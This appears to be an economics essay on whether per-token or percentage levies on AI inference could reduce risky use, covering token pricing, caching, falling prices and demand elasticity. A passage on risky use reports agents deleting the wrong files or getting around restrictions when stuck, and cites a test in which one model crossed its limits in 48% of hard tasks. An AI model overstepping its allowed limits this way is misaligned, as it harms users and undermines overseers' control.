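# Inference prices and per-query levies as means of limiting risky AI use

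## How AI use is sold, and what counts as risky use

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an output. Each run uses chips and electricity, and the companies that offer inference bill most business customers by the token, a small piece of text or data that a model reads or writes. An inference levy would add a tax to that bill, charged per token, per query or as a share of the price. Most people who have proposed one want to raise revenue or slow the loss of jobs. But governments also tax tobacco and fuel partly to reduce their use, and an inference levy might similarly reduce AI use that endangers others, such as fraud, cyberattacks, or damage by unsupervised agents (models that work through many steps, using tools, with little human input).

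For a levy to reduce harm from AI use, four things must happen in turn. The levy must raise the price users pay, and the higher price must lead them to buy fewer tokens. The tokens they give up must include a fair share of risky use, not just the least valuable harmless use. Finally, the harm itself must fall, which it won't if the people causing it switch to an untaxed supplier or manage with fewer tokens.

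*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. The paper attributes the growth to agents.

### Why some tokens cost more than others

Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a token is roughly four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Suppliers quote prices in dollars per million tokens, with different rates for different kinds of token. OpenAI explains to its enterprise customers that the total is calculated by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by the rate for that kind and adding the results.

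Output costs more than input because the chip processes it less efficiently. A model reads a whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip must fetch the model's weights and the stored context from memory. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that the chip therefore spends most of the writing phase loading data rather than calculating. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that Meta's Llama 3 70B, running on Nvidia's H100 chip, uses about 17% of the chip's arithmetic capacity when writing and probably 50% or more when reading. On those figures, input should cost about a third as much as output, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now mostly charge a fifth as much.

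Many current models also "reason" before they answer, drafting and checking in text the customer never sees. OpenAI bills these hidden tokens as output, and an answer can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, according to its *Reasoning models*. In *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, the programmer Willison (2026) asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With the same request and token prices, the drawing from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, cost 11.55 cents at the "high" reasoning setting and 88.71 cents at "max". Willison therefore thinks comparing models by price per token no longer makes much sense.

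Cached tokens are the cheapest. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that when a customer sends text the model has already processed, the supplier can reuse the stored intermediate results. The supplier passes on part of the saving. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input rate to store text for five minutes and twice the input rate to store it for an hour. Each later reading costs a tenth of the input rate on most of its models, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable model for technical work. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same pricing structure, with storage for 30 minutes or 12 hours.

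### The bill for one answer and for a long run

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the prices for one of the two strongest models on public sale: $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens reread from the cache. GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same, except that cached input is $0.40 per million tokens. The smallest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, an eightieth of the flagship prices.

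A single chat answer might use 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of them for hidden reasoning, as in a sample call in OpenAI's documentation. At Fable 5.2's rates, the input would cost 0.06 cents and the output 4.74 cents, for a total of 4.8 cents.

An agent runs up its bill differently. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program around it sends the entire history again at each step: the instructions, every file opened, every command result, everything the model has written. Suppose a run starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each later step adds 2,000 tokens to the context, and at every step the model writes 400. With a starting context *S* and *a* tokens added per step, a run of *n* steps rereads

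(*n* − 1)*S* + *a*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2

tokens, which grows with the square of the number of steps. The table applies Fable 5.2's rates, with the agent's new input at 1.25 times the input rate, Anthropic's usual charge for five-minute storage.

| Use | Reread from cache | New input | Output | Bill | Bill without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chat answer | 0 | 75 | 1,186 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
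| Agent, 100 steps | 11.7 million | 218,000 | 40,000 | $6.12 | $96.80 |
| Agent, 200 steps | 43.4 million | 418,000 | 80,000 | $16.06 | $353.60 |
| Agent, 400 steps | 166.8 million | 818,000 | 160,000 | $47.94 | $1,347.20 |

A loop with four times as many steps uses fourteen times as many tokens and costs nearly eight times as much. Without the cache discount, few people would run one for long.

Real agent runs also consist mostly of rereading. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) covers ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work used 0.99 billion tokens, of which 94.8% were reread context and 0.36% were output. Over a session, the reread context grew from about 70,000 tokens per call to 372,000, while the output per call hardly changed. One engineer is a small sample, but Bai and colleagues found the same imbalance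 when they ran eight models on 500 programming tasks, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code with several exchanges, and most of the difference was input.

The share of spending that goes to rereading depends on the discount. exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, written by developers of a coding agent, assumes the older rate of a tenth of the input price. At that rate, rereading becomes the largest expense once a conversation reaches 20,000 tokens. In *Watch out for cache read costs*, Alderson extended a session to 100 turns on Claude Opus 5, and the bill rose from $2.32 to $21.34, with rereading making up 76% of it. The same 100 turns cost $0.19 on DeepSeek V4-Flash, a cheap Chinese model. Fable 5.2's discount is four times deeper. At its rates, the engineer's ten weeks would cost about $820, and rereading would account for less than a quarter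 of that despite making up 95% of the tokens.

A levy has to be based on either tokens or dollars, and one can rise much faster than the other. Caching makes rereading cheaper, but, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, the model still processes just as many tokens. The 100-step agent run in the table uses about 9,500 times as many tokens as the chat answer but costs only about 127 times as much. A levy of one dollar per million tokens of every kind would add an eighth of a cent to the chat answer, under 3% of its price. It would add $12 to the agent run, nearly tripling its cost. A levy of 10% of the bill would raise the cost of both by 10%.

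All of these bills depend on the model being hosted, meaning that customers reach it through a company's servers, where the company can count and charge for use. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware, paying for machines and power but not for tokens. A model can be both hosted and open-weight. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10 per million tokens and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. Willison reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it above GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship.

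### Three kinds of risky use

Risky use here means use that may harm people other than the user. It covers deliberate misuse, accidents in long unattended runs, and harm from the volume of use. There is no reason to expect all three to depend on token counts in the same way.

Deliberate misuse can be very cheap. Anthropic warns that people could misuse Fable 5.2's abilities to mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons. A person seeking help with a weapon may need only a few good answers, at a few cents each, and no tax that ordinary customers would tolerate would make those answers expensive. An attack on a computer network may take an agent days of trial and error, so the token bill could be substantial. But the attacker will weigh that bill against what the attack might bring in. Suppliers rely mainly on screening. Anthropic diverts many queries on biology and cybersecurity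 to less capable models and relaxes the safeguards for teams that pass a verification program. OpenAI charges double GPT-6 Astra's rates for its specialized cyber model, but it also sells the model under a program called Trusted Access.

An agent can cause harm without anyone intending it, for example by deleting the wrong files or getting around a restriction because it can't finish the task otherwise. Longer runs plausibly make such accidents more likely. If every step carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake, a run of 100 steps would go wrong about 10% of the time and a run of 400 steps about 33%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally dangerous, but there is some reason to think that very long runs are worse than their length alone implies, because an agent that has run up a big bill is often stuck. Bai and colleagues found that models used more tokens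 on the tasks that every model failed than on those that every model solved, and that the most expensive attempts at a task involved far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) also reports, from earlier studies, that failed attempts cost more than successful ones.

Agents are also prone to overstep their limits when they are stuck. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its limits when a task is hard or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, crossed the limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol is also cheaper, at $4 and $20 per million tokens against $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. A levy that moved customers from the newer model to the older one could therefore reduce their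 spending but lead to more accidents.

A single spam or scam message seldom does much harm, so the total harm depends on how many are sent. It therefore rises roughly in step with token use, as a per-token levy would require. But a message that takes 200 tokens of instructions and 300 tokens of text costs only $0.00017 on the cheapest models, or $170 for a million messages. The same messages would cost $13,600 on Fable 5.2, but a scammer has little reason to use a flagship model for this. A levy that doubled the price of the cheapest models would add $170 to a campaign that reaches a million people.

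### Externality, Pigouvian levy and elasticity

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, a garden bonfire may ruin the neighbors' washing, and the person who lit it pays nothing for the damage. A Pigouvian levy, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. If each bonfire does $5 of damage, the levy is $5, and people will light only the fires that are worth more than that to them.

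The bonfire example works because one fire does about as much damage as another. Nearly all tokens, by contrast, harm nobody, but a few thousand in the wrong hands might contribute to a catastrophe. A single rate per token, even one set at the average harm, would be too high for almost every user and far too low for the dangerous ones. The case for a uniform levy is strongest where harm rises with quantity, as it does with spam and perhaps with long agent runs.

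The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price changes by 1%, written here as a positive number. If a bakery raises its prices by 10% and sells 5% fewer loaves, the elasticity is 0.5. If demand for tokens had the same elasticity, a levy that raised the price to users by 10% would lead them to buy about 5% fewer tokens. Harm could fall by more than 5% if the lost use came mainly from spam or from agents stuck in loops, and it could stay the same if the lost use came from students and small businesses.

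## How fast inference prices are falling

A 10% levy on token prices would be smaller than the changes that often occur in those prices within a few months. The trend depends on which price is measured. The price of a fixed level of ability is falling steeply, but the list price of the best models has risen in 2026. The average price firms pay per token has roughly halved since early 2026. The cost of a finished task has risen in some cases and fallen in others, because newer models may use more or fewer tokens.

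### The price of a fixed level of ability

A model that matches last year's best usually costs far less to use than that model did. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and software engineering falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates a factor of thirteen, based on the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance across all models and reasoning settings.

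Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with estimates of each model's ability, based on benchmark scores. For models of equal ability, the price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59%. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, applied a similar method to models sold through OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. They weighted each model by the number of tokens sold and found a fall of 71% a year.

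Epoch's and Zhu's results differ partly because Epoch tracks the best deal available at each moment, while Zhu averages over all models on sale, including ones that few people have reason to buy. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the price of the cheapest capable model in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on how capable the model had to be. The period Zhu studied also excludes 2024 and the price cuts of autumn 2026, and Zhu measures the price of tokens, whereas Epoch measures the cost of completing tasks.

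Zhu found that the decline comes almost entirely from new models, as did Zhang and colleagues. In Zhu's data, prices of models already on sale fell by 7% a year, so a customer who never changed models would have seen little of the decline. Half of the overall decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. Prices did not fall from January to July 2026.

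### The list price of the best model

In 2026, prices fell sharply for the cheapest models but not for the best ones. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced the largest cut, 80% on GPT-5.6 Luna, which was then the company's cheapest model. The table lists this and other changes, in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Date | Model | Before | After |
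|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | OpenAI's flagship, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | $2.50 / $15 | $5 / $30 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| By October | Luna, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| November | OpenAI's flagship, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
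| December 1 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 |
| January 1, 2027 (scheduled) | Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1.50 / $7.50 |

Luna's price fell by at least 90% in about three months. But over the year, the input price of OpenAI's flagship rose from $2.50 to $10 and then fell to $8, more than triple its price in early April. Anthropic's prices followed a similar pattern. The investor Tunguz (2026) notes that Fable 5 launched in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Fable 5.2 costs $40.

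The same split appears over a longer period. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) fitted trends to 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest group of models and every 1.55 years for the middle group. Flagship prices followed no clear trend. But Du defines the groups by price, so a flagship that fell below $5 per million input tokens would drop out of its group, making a decline among flagships harder to detect. Still, Zhu gives a reason to expect little decline: suppliers tend to launch a new model at close to the price of the models it surpasses, so customers get more ability for the same money.

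Google's increase came at the end of an introductory offer. Google Cloud had published the higher prices for Carbon and Argon in advance, and *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they took effect on December 1, when the cached rate also doubled. Zhang and colleagues found that the prices of existing models, weighted by tokens, rose by about 11% a year, because Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had earlier raised the prices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash after many customers had adopted them. A low launch price is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay cheap.

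### What firms pay per token

Firms' effective price, the average they pay after discounts, caching and their choice of models, can move quite differently from list prices. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) compared costs for OpenRouter customers who switched from mainly using GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, using the three days before the launch and the four days after it. The list price had doubled, but these customers' average cost per million tokens rose by 49% to 92%, depending on prompt length. For prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's answers were 19% to 34% shorter, so a smaller share of the tokens were expensive output.

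The broadest evidence comes from Ramp, which manages spending for American businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the effective price fell by 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that between August 1 and early September, the effective price fell by 38% to $0.48 for OpenAI's customers and by 22% to $0.90 for Anthropic's.

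Prices kept falling in the autumn. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported on October 22 that Ramp's index was down 48% from its peak, which Ramp by then put at $1.22 in late February. A second index, from the data company Silicon Data, had fallen 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to less than $1.

These indexes reflect changes in usage as well as price cuts. Customers have moved to cheaper models. Ramp found that the share of tokens going to frontier models fell from 53% in August to 45% in September. Longer agent runs also lower the average, because most of their tokens are earlier text being reread at a low price. In Summerville's figures, GPT-5.4 cost an average of $4.89 per million tokens for prompts under 2,000 tokens and $0.71 for prompts over 128,000, at the same list price. A firm that moved its work from short chats to long agent runs could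 therefore see its effective price fall by 85% while its total bill rose. Growth in autonomous use thus caused some of the fall in 2026, and the fall may also have contributed to that growth.

The indexes also start from a peak. Over a longer period, from February 2024 to October 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter fell only 17% a year. Buyers used part of the savings from falling prices to switch to better models.

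### The cost of a finished task

A low price per token saves little if a model uses many more tokens. When Willison compared models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list price and the same score of 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of ability, but running the tests cost $5,324 with GPT-6 Astra and $13,129 with Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon reached the same score for $2,407 at its introductory price.

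The cost of a task can rise even when the list price falls. GPT-6.2 Astra's list price is 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. The cost of Willison's pelican drawing fell 37% at the "high" reasoning setting, from 18.37 cents to 11.55 cents, but rose 40% at "max", from 63.21 cents to 88.71 cents.

The cost of a task that older models could already do has probably fallen very quickly. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at 6% of their cost per task. OpenAI sells the model, but its figure is close to Epoch's estimate of a thirteenfold yearly fall. Zhu couldn't establish any decline in cost per task, but had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026. The data also covered just 14 of the 87 models that Epoch identified as the cheapest for their performance. This is too little data to count as evidence against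 Epoch's estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues found, however, that the cost of using frontier models to their full ability was rising three- to eighteen-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A scam that last year's models could already write now costs a small fraction of what it did, but an attack that needs the newest model working for days at its highest setting may cost more than any attack that was possible a year ago.

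### Why tokens get cheaper while chips get more expensive

GPUs, the chips that run most models, became more expensive to rent in 2026 while tokens became cheaper, according to Phillips (2026) in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. But in early August, Tunguz (2026) found in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* that short-term rents for Nvidia's B200 chip had stayed flat, although the price of one type of memory used in AI chips had risen by 20%.

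Token prices can fall even while chip rents rise, because a supplier's cost per token is the hourly rent for a chip divided by the number of tokens it produces in that hour. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time. A million tokens then cost 30 cents. If the rent rises to $4 but the chip now produces 20 million tokens an hour, the cost falls to 20 cents.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work. Rent per unit would have had to rise by almost 80% to keep the cost of that work from falling.

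Better software accounts for some of the gain. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite many of its kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chip, and reports that this helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Model design contributes too. Du gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Small models such as Luna can also now do work that used to need large ones.

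Competition has pushed prices down further. OpenAI's two reported efficiency gains would together lower costs by about 30%, far less than the 80% cut to Luna's price. OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, but Phillips cites a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic as another cause. Du attributes nearly all of the long-run decline to productivity and almost none to cheaper GPU hardware. But Du measures productivity as whatever the other factors leave unexplained, so it may include the effect of thinner profit margins.

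PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving the models and that private lenders are covering the difference. If that is right, some of the decline could reverse when the lending stops. High chip rents would also push prices up, and demand for chips shows little sign of easing. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its computing costs are growing fourfold each year.

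### How soon falling prices offset a levy

Suppose a levy adds a fixed percentage to the price and users bear all of it. Let τ be the levy rate, so that 10% is 0.1, and let δ be the yearly rate at which the pre-tax price falls, measured in logs. After *t* years, the pre-tax price is e^(−δ*t*) times what it was at the start. The taxed price is back at the original pre-tax level when (1 + τ)e^(−δ*t*) = 1, which gives

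*t* = ln(1 + τ) / δ.

Ramp's effective price fell from $1.15 to $0.68 in about six months, so the continuous rate of decline, δ, was about ln(1.15/0.68)/0.5 = 1.05 a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 10% levy in ln(1.1)/1.05 = 0.09 years, or about 33 days. The other price series give very different results.

| Price | Yearly fall | δ | Months to offset a 10% levy | Months to offset a 100% levy |
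|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models already on sale (Zhu) | 7% | 0.07 | 16.3 | 119 |
| Average paid on OpenRouter (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% | 0.19 | 6.1 | 45 |
| Equal ability, unweighted (Zhu) | 40% | 0.51 | 2.2 | 16.3 |
| Firms' effective price, March to September 2026 (Ramp) | 65% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Equal ability, weighted by use (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% | 1.24 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| Cheapest route to a given performance (Epoch AI) | 92% | 2.56 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

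A firm that keeps using the same model in the same way is closest to the first row, and would feel a 10% levy for more than a year. Someone who always looks for the cheapest model that can do a job is closer to the last row, and I expect most scammers are in that group. The Ramp figure is probably too high as a long-run rate, since it starts from a peak and includes changes in what firms buy.

A levy still reduces use after falling prices have offset it. After 33 days, a firm facing the 10% levy would again pay $1.15 per million tokens. Without the levy, it would pay about $1.05 and buy more tokens. This difference lasts as long as the levy does, however far prices fall.

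The offset time matters more for uses that become worthwhile only below a certain price. If a spam campaign becomes profitable once tokens cost less than some fixed amount, a 10% levy delays it by about a month at Ramp's rate and a 100% levy by about eight months, but neither prevents it. To keep the taxed price at its original level, the government would have to keep raising the levy, to 186% after one year and over 700% after two.

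A fixed levy per token, by contrast, doesn't shrink as prices fall. A levy of ten cents per million tokens would have added 10% to GPT-5.6 Luna's input price before the July cut and 50% after it. It would double GPT-6 Luna's input price, and no later price cut could bring the total below ten cents.

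## How strongly demand for tokens responds to price

When one company raises the price of its tokens by 10%, it probably loses between 7% and 10% of its sales. Many of the customers it loses switch to another supplier, so a levy that raised every company's price at once would reduce total use by less. No study has measured how the whole market responds to price. The existing studies cover cases where some prices changed and others didn't, so their estimates are probably higher than the effect a levy would have in its first few months.

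### Different prices for the same model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to measure how demand for tokens responds to price. It uses price and usage data from OpenRouter and records of individual firms' use from Microsoft's Azure cloud, though its price estimates rely on OpenRouter alone.

Better models cost more and also sell more, so a simple comparison of prices and sales can make customers look indifferent to price when they are really paying for quality. To get around this, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model. The model is the same at every host, but the prices differ widely and change fairly often. They estimated

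log(tokens) = −ε log(price) + controls + fixed effects,

where ε is the elasticity. The controls are the host's speed, its delay before the first token, and the longest prompt it accepts. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each date, model or host, which absorbs whatever is peculiar to it. The data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one host's sales of one model on one day.

| What the fixed effects hold constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
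|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each date, and each host's version of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate still mixes good models with bad ones, which hides part of the response to price. The second compares hosts of the same model, but a cheap host might also be more reliable. The third uses only changes in a host's price relative to other hosts of the same model on the same day, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between hosts, such as reliability. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity could be above or below one.

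Some of this response may come from OpenRouter's routing software rather than from customers. Customers can choose a host themselves or leave the choice to the software, which takes price into account. A host that cuts its price can therefore gain traffic without any customer making a decision, as Demirer and colleagues point out. A levy of the same percentage on every host would leave the cheapest host the cheapest, so it would not cause the software to shift traffic between hosts.

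The larger problem is that 1.11 is the elasticity of one host's sales, not of the whole market's. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 tokens, and one raises its price by 10% and loses 11 tokens in sales. If nine of those go to the other host, total use falls by only two tokens. If both hosts raise their prices by 10%, each loses 11 tokens and gains nine, so total use falls by 2%. The elasticity is then 1.1 for each host but only 0.2 for the market. Demirer and colleagues don't estimate the market's elasticity, but they infer by the same logic that it is substantially smaller than their estimates.

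A second study of OpenRouter, Lisk's *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), suggests that the gap could be very large. It estimates an average elasticity of 0.78 for one company's models within a quality tier, but its equations imply only about 0.11 if every price on OpenRouter rises together. The lower figure depends on Lisk's assumption that OpenRouter handles half of the relevant market, so it isn't a measurement.

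OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by editing one line of code. In the Azure data, about half of firms used a single model in mid-2025, and most of the others did over 90% of their work on one model. Firms like these would probably respond less to a single supplier's price than OpenRouter's customers do.

### Why expensive models still sell

Comparing different models gives a much lower figure. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, plotted each model's average cost against its total use. A model that was 10% cheaper was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, which would mean an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. They conclude that demand is relatively inelastic.

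Like Demirer and colleagues' first estimate, this comparison is flawed because it doesn't account for differences in quality. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 15 cents, yet Sonnet handled about one and a half times as many tokens. Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small Chinese model, cost five cents and handled about one nine-thousandth as many as Sonnet. These figures don't show that Anthropic could raise its price thirteenfold and keep its customers. Aubakirova and colleagues say they did not try to establish cause and effect.

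If a few dollars of tokens save a programmer an hour, the programmer's employer will hardly notice a 10% levy. Aubakirova and colleagues think hobbyists and automated pipelines are much more sensitive to cost. An average elasticity may therefore combine users who would barely respond to a levy with others who would cut back sharply.

To adjust for quality, Zhang and colleagues compared models of similar measured ability on OpenRouter and found an elasticity of about 0.7. They also estimated how a model's share of use responded to changes in its own list price, and found an elasticity of 0.87 (95% interval 0.36 to 1.49).

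There is a theoretical reason to think these figures are too low. A seller facing an elasticity below one could raise its price, lose proportionately fewer sales, and collect more money while serving fewer tokens. A seller that wants profit would keep raising its price until its customers became more sensitive to it. Zhang and colleagues consider a margin of 73% of the price typical, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4 in their pricing model. The argument assumes that AI companies set prices to maximize profit. If PitchBook is right that the lowest prices are below cost, some companies are trying to win customers instead, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

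Zhang and colleagues' estimates all concern how customers divide their tokens among models. The equations take the platform's total as given, so even the 1.4 figure doesn't measure how much the total would shrink if every price rose.

### The discount of July and August 2026

Most price changes in these studies were small, but OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a very large one. From July 27 to August 14, 2026, OpenRouter's customers paid half price for two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Together with OpenAI's list-price cuts of July 30, the discount lowered Terra's input price from $2.50 to $1 per million tokens and Luna's from $1 to 10 cents. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, stayed at full price.

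OpenRouter compared average daily use during the discount with average daily use from July 8 to July 26. The implied elasticity is the log of the change in tokens divided by the log of the change in price, which for Terra is ln(5.6)/ln(2.5) = 1.9.

| Model | Fall in price from July 30 | Use during the discount, relative to before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 1.9 |
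| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.1 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | – |

The price was only 50% lower for the first three days, and allowing for that would raise the two elasticities to about 2.0 and 1.3. Dividing out Sol's growth would lower them slightly. Either way, customers clearly responded to the price cut, and use of Sol also jumped immediately when it got its own 50% discount on August 17.

These elasticities are still a poor guide to how demand across the whole market responds to price. Terra and Luna went from 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens to 7.8%, and OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of that gain in share came from other companies' models. Most of the rest came from other OpenAI models. A levy that raised every price together would not have given these customers the same reason to switch.

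The shares don't measure how many tokens moved between models, though, because when one model's share rises, another's must fall, even if all the extra use is new. Use of other companies' models rose slowly during the discount. The platform normally grows by several percent a week, so the discount may have drawn away some of the work that rivals would otherwise have gained. But much of the use of Terra and Luna may also have been new.

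The models were also new. OpenAI had launched all three on July 9, so the comparison period covers their first weeks, when many customers were only beginning to try them. Use of Sol stayed flat, which suggests that newness explains little of the increase. But Sol is an imperfect control, because some customers who would otherwise have adopted it may have chosen a discounted model instead.

The price of both models doubled when the discount ended on August 14, yet their combined daily use rose by another 38%. OpenRouter attributes the rise mostly to "a few whales", or very large accounts. Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used Terra or Luna during the discount, only 32% used either again in the next six days.

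If a few accounts could raise the total by a third while most customers were absent, a few accounts may also have produced much of the original increase. The implied elasticities would then reflect only a few decisions, and another discount might give quite different numbers. The aftermath also suggests that a price rise may not undo the effect of an earlier cut, since a firm that has tested a model and built it into its software has a reason to stay when the price goes up. But six days is too short to show how long it would stay, and Luna still cost 80% less than at launch.

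### Slow responses

Customers take time to react to prices. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about a third of a change in models' shares happens within three weeks, half within five and a half weeks, and about two thirds within two months. Customers have to test a new model on their own work and adapt their software before they benefit from switching. Estimates based on daily price changes or a 19-day discount may therefore miss much of the eventual response.

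Deciding to start using AI for a task may take longer still. Demirer and colleagues think this delay could make the long-run elasticity much higher than their estimates. A firm won't redesign its customer service because tokens are cheaper this week, but it might after prices have fallen for two years.

The growth of the market seems to support this, but price can explain only part of it. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenRouter's weekly use rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the average price per token fell by 17% a year. If the falling price were the only cause, the elasticity would have to be about 19, which is absurd. The price of a given level of ability fell faster, by 71% a year, and using that price gives an elasticity of 2.9. Even this is probably too high, because models also gained abilities that were not available at any price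 in 2024, and OpenRouter became better known.

Zhang and colleagues report that coding agents on OpenRouter used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while the price of a given level of ability was falling. Cheaper tokens may have led people to give agents longer tasks, but agents had also become better at long tasks, which would have made those tasks more attractive at any price. When Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price on tokens per request, even the sign of the estimate depended on the method.

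The launches that Demirer and colleagues examined are better evidence that low prices create new use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, sold at a similar price, fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was cheap and fast but not especially capable. Its use grew without visibly reducing use of other models, and total use grew too. OpenAI expected a similar effect from its July price cuts, which it said would make high-volume work economical at much greater scale.

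Researchers disagree about whether such growth has a limit. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand from reasoning models has no natural saturation point, because more computing keeps improving the answers. Cloud computing, the closest older market, gives some reason to doubt this. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates of its price elasticity, which was 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013 but mostly between 0.63 and 0.94 in one more recent study and about 0.5 in another. These estimates show that demand for computing can remain fairly insensitive to price after years of growth, though they don't prove that demand became less sensitive as the market matured, because the studies cover different customers.

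### The Jevons effect

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but steam power became so much cheaper that people used far more of it. Many people expect AI to follow the same pattern.

Whether it does depends on the elasticity. If the number of tokens people buy is *N* = *Ap*^(−ε), where *p* is the price and *A* is a constant, total spending is

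*pN* = *Ap*^(1−ε).

When the price of tokens falls, total spending on them rises only if ε is greater than one. If the price fell because each token now needs less computing, the total amount of computing also rises only if ε is greater than one. The table shows what happens when the price halves for this reason.

| Elasticity | Change in tokens | Change in spending and computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | +8% | −46% |
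| 0.78 | +72% | −14% |
| 1.11 | +116% | +8% |

The number of tokens rises in every row because any price cut increases use when the elasticity is above zero. The threshold of one matters only for spending and computing. If the price falls but each token needs as much computing as before, as when profit margins shrink, total computing rises in proportion to tokens, whatever the elasticity.

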